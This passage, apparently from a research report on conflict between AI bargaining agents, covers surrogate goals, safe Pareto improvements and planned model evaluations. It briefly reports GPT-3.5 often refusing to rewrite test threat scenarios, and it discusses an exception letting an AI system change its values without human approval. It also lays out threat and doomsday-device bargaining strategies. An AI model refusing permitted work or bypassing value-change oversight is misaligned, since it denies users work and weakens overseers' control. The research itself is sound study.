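A and B could each make the right kind of commitment, and both did. They fought because one commitment specified 0.70 and the other 0.55. Neither would have known which number to choose even with more power to bind itself. In Fearon's example of preventive war, by contrast, a reliable promise to keep splitting the territory 60 to 40 would remove the reason to fight, because both sides already know they would prefer that promise to war.

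A third party might solve the problem by deciding which commitments are possible. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018, preliminary draft) proves that a suitable protocol for making commitments can always achieve an efficient outcome, whereas the theorem of Kalai and colleagues allows inefficient equilibria alongside efficient ones. If lacking such a protocol counts as a commitment problem, then so does every clash of demands. But by that standard, most conflict over private information would also be a commitment problem, since conditional disclosure could prevent it, and Fearon's list would have only one item.

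Ellingsen and Miettinen's result falls under the inability-to-commit explanation, even though the parties fight because they have made incompatible commitments. The players predict each other correctly, but neither can reliably promise to hold back as long as the other does.

When commitments never fail, the game becomes a form of Chicken, and the equilibria in which one player takes everything are efficient, however unfair. The players can still clash, either through miscoordination, when each expects the other not to commit, or because both choose at random. A small increase in reliability, from nearly certain to certain, therefore changes how the same kind of clash is classified.

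"Incompatible commitments" therefore describes how a conflict happens, and the underlying cause can vary:

| Conflict | Is there an efficient equilibrium? | Does each side predict the other correctly? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | No | Yes | A reliable promise about later demands |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen's clash, with commitments that can fail | No | Yes | A reliable promise not to attempt a commitment |
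| The long war in *The Power to Hurt* | Yes | Yes | Moving together to a better equilibrium |
| The crash between two confident drivers | Yes | No | One driver learning the other's choice in time |

Only the crash is clearly outside Fearon's categories and also depends on a wrong guess. The case for a separate cause rests on conflicts like this one rather than on all conflicts between two binding demands.

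### Would rational players work out what to expect?

Two players have what economists call common knowledge of rationality when both are rational, each knows that the other is rational, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This lets them predict each other in some games, but not all. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a rational player defects whatever it expects the other to do, so anyone who knows that the other player is rational knows what that player will do.

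Full information does not determine the outcome in Chicken. A can rationally dare if A expects B to swerve, and B can rationally swerve if B expects A to dare. A can therefore justify daring without supposing that B is irrational, and B can justify daring in the same way. All four combinations of moves remain possible, including the crash that happens when both dare.

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that the players' choices form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and also knows what the other has chosen. This is almost true by definition, since each is then making its best reply to the other's actual choice. But the two drivers do not know each other's choices.

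Their main theorem for two players requires less. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other's possible moves. If each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form an equilibrium. The theorem fails if any of these conditions is dropped or much weakened, although players may still reach an equilibrium by luck.

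If the two confident drivers knew each other's conjectures, they could see the mistake. Suppose A learns that B thinks A is 95 per cent likely to swerve. A also knows that B is rational, so A can work out that B will dare and can no longer believe that B will probably swerve. The theorem does not explain how A would learn B's conjecture, and B has no obvious way to prove what it expects.

The drivers can crash even if they know each other's conjectures. Suppose each thinks the other is exactly 90 per cent likely to swerve, and both know this. Each expects a payoff of −0.1 whether they dare or swerve, so either move is rational and both drivers may dare. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem guarantees that their conjectures form an equilibrium, but not that their actual moves do.

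With three or more players, the requirements are stricter, because two players may disagree about what a third will do. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. There is no obvious reason to expect a common prior among systems that rival companies have trained separately. Such systems may interpret the same evidence differently even after exchanging everything they know.

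## Ways to avoid or soften a clash of demands

Some proposals for dealing with incompatible commitments are meant to make the parties' demands compatible, while others are meant to replace war with something less destructive if the demands clash. The first group includes using agents that accept several fairness rules, the boomerang protocol's waiting period, and the next three proposals.

### Agreeing on a rule before the systems meet

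Two developers whose AI systems may one day bargain with each other could agree in advance on a bargaining solution for both systems to use. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk argued for this kind of coordination in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), and also argued that developers are better placed to solve the problem than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. Developers could build separate systems that bargain compatibly, or build a single system together.

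In the ten-unit example, the developers could choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives the players 6.67 and 3.33, or Nash's, which gives them 5 each. Player 1's developer prefers the first and player 2's prefers the second, so they face the same dispute as their systems. But the developers can talk, revise their proposals and toss a coin before any commitment is binding. A coin toss between the two rules would give the players 5.83 and 4.17 on average, while a clash would give them nothing.

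Choosing a rule is easier if neither developer knows whether its system will be player 1 or player 2. A developer with an equal chance of each can expect 5 units under either rule, so it has little reason to fight over which one to adopt. The longer developers wait, the more they are likely to learn about who would gain from each rule.

Such an agreement binds only the developers who join it, and they would need a way to check that a rival's system follows the agreed rule. Training may not even produce the rule the developers intended, as happened in some of Stastny and colleagues' runs.

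### Careful commitments and layers of fallback

Parties without a prior agreement could still make more careful commitments. Clifton gives the example of two agents that can each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. Either agent can instead commit to carrying out the threat only if the other rejects a particular split. An agent should prefer this milder commitment if the split gives it more than it expects from an exchange of threats. Clifton suggests estimating that expectation from the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random.

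In that equilibrium, A and B each make their higher demand with probability 0.75. On average, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.30, which add up to only 0.85 because war destroys some of the value. Any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.70 is therefore better for both. Nash's rule divides the remaining 0.15 equally, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. If both commit to that split, they avoid war.

Clifton calls this mechanism brittle. It relies on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Suppose A and B both want to share the savings from peace equally, but B puts its own chance of winning a war at 0.42 instead of 0.40. B then claims 0.395 of the territory and A claims 0.625. These claims exceed the whole territory by a fiftieth, so they go to war. Clifton suggests that agents could commit to a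 more robust procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

Adding layers can also make a commitment less brittle. A could commit to demanding 0.70, but add that if B has made a clashing demand with a matching fallback clause, A will accept 0.625 and B will get 0.375. A further clause could cover fallbacks that don't match. Each layer prevents some wars, provided the two commitments share at least one.

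However, a generous fallback makes a high demand safe. Without a fallback, A risked war by demanding 0.70 instead of 0.55, but now A gets 0.70 if B gives way and 0.625 if B doesn't, so A never has a reason to demand 0.55. B likewise has no reason to demand only 0.45. The Center on Long-Term Risk had a similar worry about its AI systems that each demand 60 per cent, since an opponent could exploit any promise to back down.

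### Turning down unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed the policy mentioned earlier for dividing $10, in which an agent rejects unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable to make. This lets the agent resist greedy demands without going to war over every difference of opinion.

Suppose B thinks A's fair share of the territory is 0.625, which is 0.125 more than A expects from war. If A demands 0.70, it stands to gain 0.20 over war. B therefore accepts with a probability just below 0.125 ÷ 0.20, or 62.5 per cent, and otherwise fights. Larger demands meet with more resistance:

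| A's demand | Chance that B accepts (just under) | A's average (just under) | B's average (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | accepts for certain | exactly 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.65 | 83% | 0.625 | 0.333 |
| 0.70 | 63% | 0.625 | 0.281 |
| 0.74 | 52% | 0.625 | 0.255 |

A does slightly worse by demanding more than B thinks fair, so a greedy A would do best to ask for 0.625. If A sincerely believes in a different rule, it loses little when the disagreement is small. If B instead refused every unfair offer, each one would lead to war.

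In the ten-unit example, player 1 might propose 6.67 for itself while player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 5. Player 2 then accepts with a probability just below 5 ÷ 6.67, or 75 per cent, so player 1 averages about 5 and player 2 about 2.5, instead of both getting nothing. If player 2 proposes an even split and player 1 thinks player 2 deserves only 3.33, player 1 accepts about two thirds of the time, and each averages about 3.33.

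The policy works only if B is really willing to fight, and in the territorial dispute B would fight more than a third of the time over a difference of 0.075. The policy also deters only opponents that adapt to it, which was DiGiovanni's objection to relying on it in a commitment race. Finally, B must be free to respond to A's demand. If both sides have already committed to fixed demands, B can no longer accept A's demand with some probability.

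### Making a clash less costly

A and B might do better to keep their demands unchanged and use a safe Pareto improvement to change what happens when the demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for games that people delegate to representatives. The people may not know how their representatives will play, or even how likely each choice is. They look for new instructions that are certain to give everyone at least as much as the original instructions would have.

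This is possible even though nobody can say what the original instructions would have led to. The representatives are given a new game with the same strategic structure but less harmful outcomes. Proofs typically assume that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way, and that they never use a strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. Under these assumptions, they will clash in the new game exactly when they would have clashed in the old one, but the clash will do less damage.

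Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, apply this idea to threats. Suppose Bob uses an AI agent to run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the agent withdraws from a market. Bob can design his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

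Clifton's earlier example of a threat shows how much this can save. There the target loses 5 to the threatener by giving in, and a threat carried out costs the threatener 2 and the target 10. Suppose the target's agent refuses 40 per cent of the time, and burning money also costs the threatener 2:

| | Threatener's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to harm the target** | 2.2 | −7 |
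| **Threat to burn money** | 2.2 | −3 |

The threatener does equally well either way, and the target does better whenever there is some chance of refusal. Neither has to know the chance. But if the agent cared less about burnt money and refused those threats 80 per cent of the time, the threatener would lose 0.6 on average by making them, so it would go back to threatening real harm.

Even if the agent treats threats against the surrogate goal and the original goal alike, the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal, which would also offset a threatener's doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine. Another option is to make the agent resist threats against the original goal more firmly, but this is dangerous if a threatener overlooks the surrogate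 goal and threatens real harm anyway.

A target that could convincingly refuse every threat would do better still, because the threatener would have no reason to make one and the target would lose nothing. Oesterheld describes this kind of problem as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. They improve on how the agents would have bargained by default, but this does not prove that agents should prefer them to every other strategy. However, refusing every threat leads to disaster if the threatener has already committed to its threat, while a surrogate goal doesn't depend on the threatener backing down.

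### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used GPT-4 to generate scenarios in which someone threatens the person a language model works for, then filtered and corrected them by hand to produce a set of 101. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. A successful method should make the model give in to both threats equally often.

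Oesterheld and colleagues compared several ways to achieve this:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour;
- a three-step procedure in which the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat if so, and then responded to the rewritten version.

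Each step of the procedure took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision was given only an ordinary threat and could not reason that burning money was harmless.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats and a sensible agent should behave as before, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 per cent. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent, and the simple prompt by more than 10 per cent when models answered without reasoning first.

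The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old, so some of their failures may have disappeared in later models. For example, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, until the prompt included an instruction not to.

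The experiment shows that developers can make an agent respond in the required way to simple threats, but not that a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and choose to target it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a business in a real dispute might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own. It is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. A threat might also harm a third party whom the surrogate threat would not.

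### Replacing a war with a simulation

Surrogate goals change what one side threatens, but A and B could instead agree to replace the war itself with a simulation. They would make the same demands as before, and if the demands clashed, they would simulate the war and accept the result. The simulated war that Clifton suggested for indivisible prizes is therefore also a safe Pareto improvement. As with Powell's lottery, both sides would do better than in a real war, provided they accept the odds and can bind themselves to the result.

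The replacement doesn't have to be peaceful. In one of the Center's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands that its own values make up half of the successor's, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. They could keep both demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Both would prefer that fight to the use of a doomsday device.

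The Center sees historical precedents in single combat, where champions fight in place of armies, and in "counting coup", a practice among Plains peoples of North America in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It acknowledges that the comparison has important limits.

Some safe Pareto improvements might not require AI systems that can read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Another is a promise to play a substitute game and apply its result to the real dispute. Others would see if a player broke such a promise, but that helps only if the damage can still be undone or if fear of later punishment deters the breach.

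### Which replacement?

A and B may agree that war is wasteful and still disagree about what should replace it. Suppose A demands 0.70 and B demands 0.45, so their demands clash. B wants to replace war with a simulated war, which would give B 0.40 on average. A wants to divide the savings from peace equally, which would give A 0.625. Both sides would do better under either replacement than in a war, but if each accepts only the one it prefers, they go to war anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements, and it repeats the original bargaining problem.

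A partial solution comes from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and each person has a favourite time. The table gives their payoffs if the assistants choose the same slot:

| Slot | Person 1 | Person 2 |
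|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This happens when each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give each program a second stage. If the first stage would end in a wasteful result, each program lists the replacement outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the original result stands. A list can depend on the other program's list, so a player can add a modest fallback without giving up a better deal that a more generous opponent might have accepted.

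Lists help because some replacements are safe to accept. Person 1 would like to hold out for slot 1, but loses nothing by also accepting slot 3 if the alternative is no meeting. Slot 3 gives person 2 a payoff of only 1, the least person 2 gets from any efficient deal, so person 2 has no reason to bargain harder to get it. Person 2 can accept slot 3 for the same reason. Both lists then include slot 3, and the meeting takes place.

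The general theorem guarantees each player at least what it would get from its own worst efficient outcome. In the game of Chicken, this limits each driver's loss to 1 instead of 10. The players don't have to predict each other correctly or play an equilibrium, so the theorem applies to exactly the kind of mistake that makes two confident drivers crash. It does require several other conditions:

- All players know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues think that conditional disclosure could help extend the method to players with private information.
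- The players choose their programs at the same time, and the programs can read each other accurately.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to accept these replacements.
- If the lists gain outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one already selected, the selection rule must not leave anyone worse off.
- A player that expects to do equally well with or without the extra replacements includes them.

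The players must also use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agreeing on one is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language, because a player can offset an unfavourable rule by changing its list.

### What the guarantee is worth

In the ten-unit example, player 1 demands 6.67 units and player 2 demands 5. These demands add up to more than ten, and a clash leaves both players with nothing. Player 1 gets at least five units in any efficient deal, because player 2 has no use for more than five. But giving all ten to player 1 is efficient, so player 2 may get nothing in an efficient deal. The theorem therefore guarantees five units to player 1 but none to player 2.

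The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the result more generously, as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. Player 1 would get 5 by conceding to player 2's demand for 5, and player 2 would get 3.33 by conceding to player 1's demand for 6.67. The players can reach these payoffs after a clash if each accepts any replacement that gives the other no more than the other would have got by conceding. Player 1 then accepts outcomes in which player 2 gets up to 3.33, and player 2 accepts outcomes in which player 1 gets up to 5. The best outcome that both accept is 5 and 3.33, which leaves 1.67 units unclaimed. This is much better than zero, but it requires more of the players than the theorem does.

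The difference is even greater in the territorial dispute. Giving the whole territory to either side is efficient, even though the other gets nothing. Since A and B can each get more than nothing from war, the theorem doesn't help them. If they instead used the more generous lists after demanding 0.70 and 0.45, A would get 0.55 and B 0.30. Each would get 0.05 more than from war, although 0.15 of the territory would go to neither side.

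The theorem is therefore most useful against conflicts so destructive that complete surrender would be better for both sides. More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily improve the result. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that players who expect larger concessions later may concede so little themselves that they end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

### Would a cheaper clash invite higher demands?

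Agents with a safe Pareto improvement may make higher demands, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Suppose that without one, A would demand 0.70 and B, fearing war, would settle for 0.30. If they agree to simulate any war instead of fighting it, B can demand 0.45 and expect 0.40 from a clash. A then gets 0.60 instead of 0.70. The simulation is better than war for both sides, but A would have done better by refusing to take part.

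Changing how agents bargain is safe only relative to the demands they would have made without the change. A will therefore want assurance that B's demand doesn't depend on A's agreement to the simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, B makes the same demand it would have made if A had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, B makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that A would refuse.

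An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose B demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not A takes part, but chose that figure because it expected A to take part. Had it known that A would refuse, it would have demanded 50 per cent. B's demand doesn't respond to A's decision, but B still demanded more because it hoped a clash would do little harm. If A refuses, B's higher demand makes a real war more likely.

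Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. It would be hard to achieve, because developers who expected their systems to have surrogate goals might make many earlier decisions differently. The order of events also matters, because an agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal and so has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. Someone else who set the demands beforehand would not have that reason. The Center therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

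The same worry affects the theorem. The Center says the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback without conditions, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only if the opponent doesn't do this appears to solve the problem, but the Center hasn't formally confirmed it. Agents may also respond to crude signs, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

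### Keeping the option open

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. An early system, or the people overseeing it, could rule them out by accident. For example, a hasty commitment to wage a real war if the other side refused a demand would prevent the two sides from fighting a simulated war instead.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems kills everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. It thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, but the system would have to judge whether a change of values was really a surrogate goal and whether anyone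 was left to ask. Developers have reason to be wary of leaving these judgements to a system whose values they don't fully trust.

The Center's April 2026 agenda includes plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. The tests would look for models that:

- recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for them;
- fail to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help;
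- misunderstand the concept or make plain errors in reasoning about other parties' incentives;
- express too much confidence about questions that specialists still dispute;
- make a high-stakes commitment without looking for relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The Center planned to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to richer simulated environments. It expected clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and was unsure how much it could learn about future models from today's. Its researchers' informal impression was that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material.

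In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The update gives no failure rates. The guide *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* covers how to run such tests, what to try next and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. The Center was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, but said very limited staff capacity was holding the work back. It planned a four-week online course in August to train more people.
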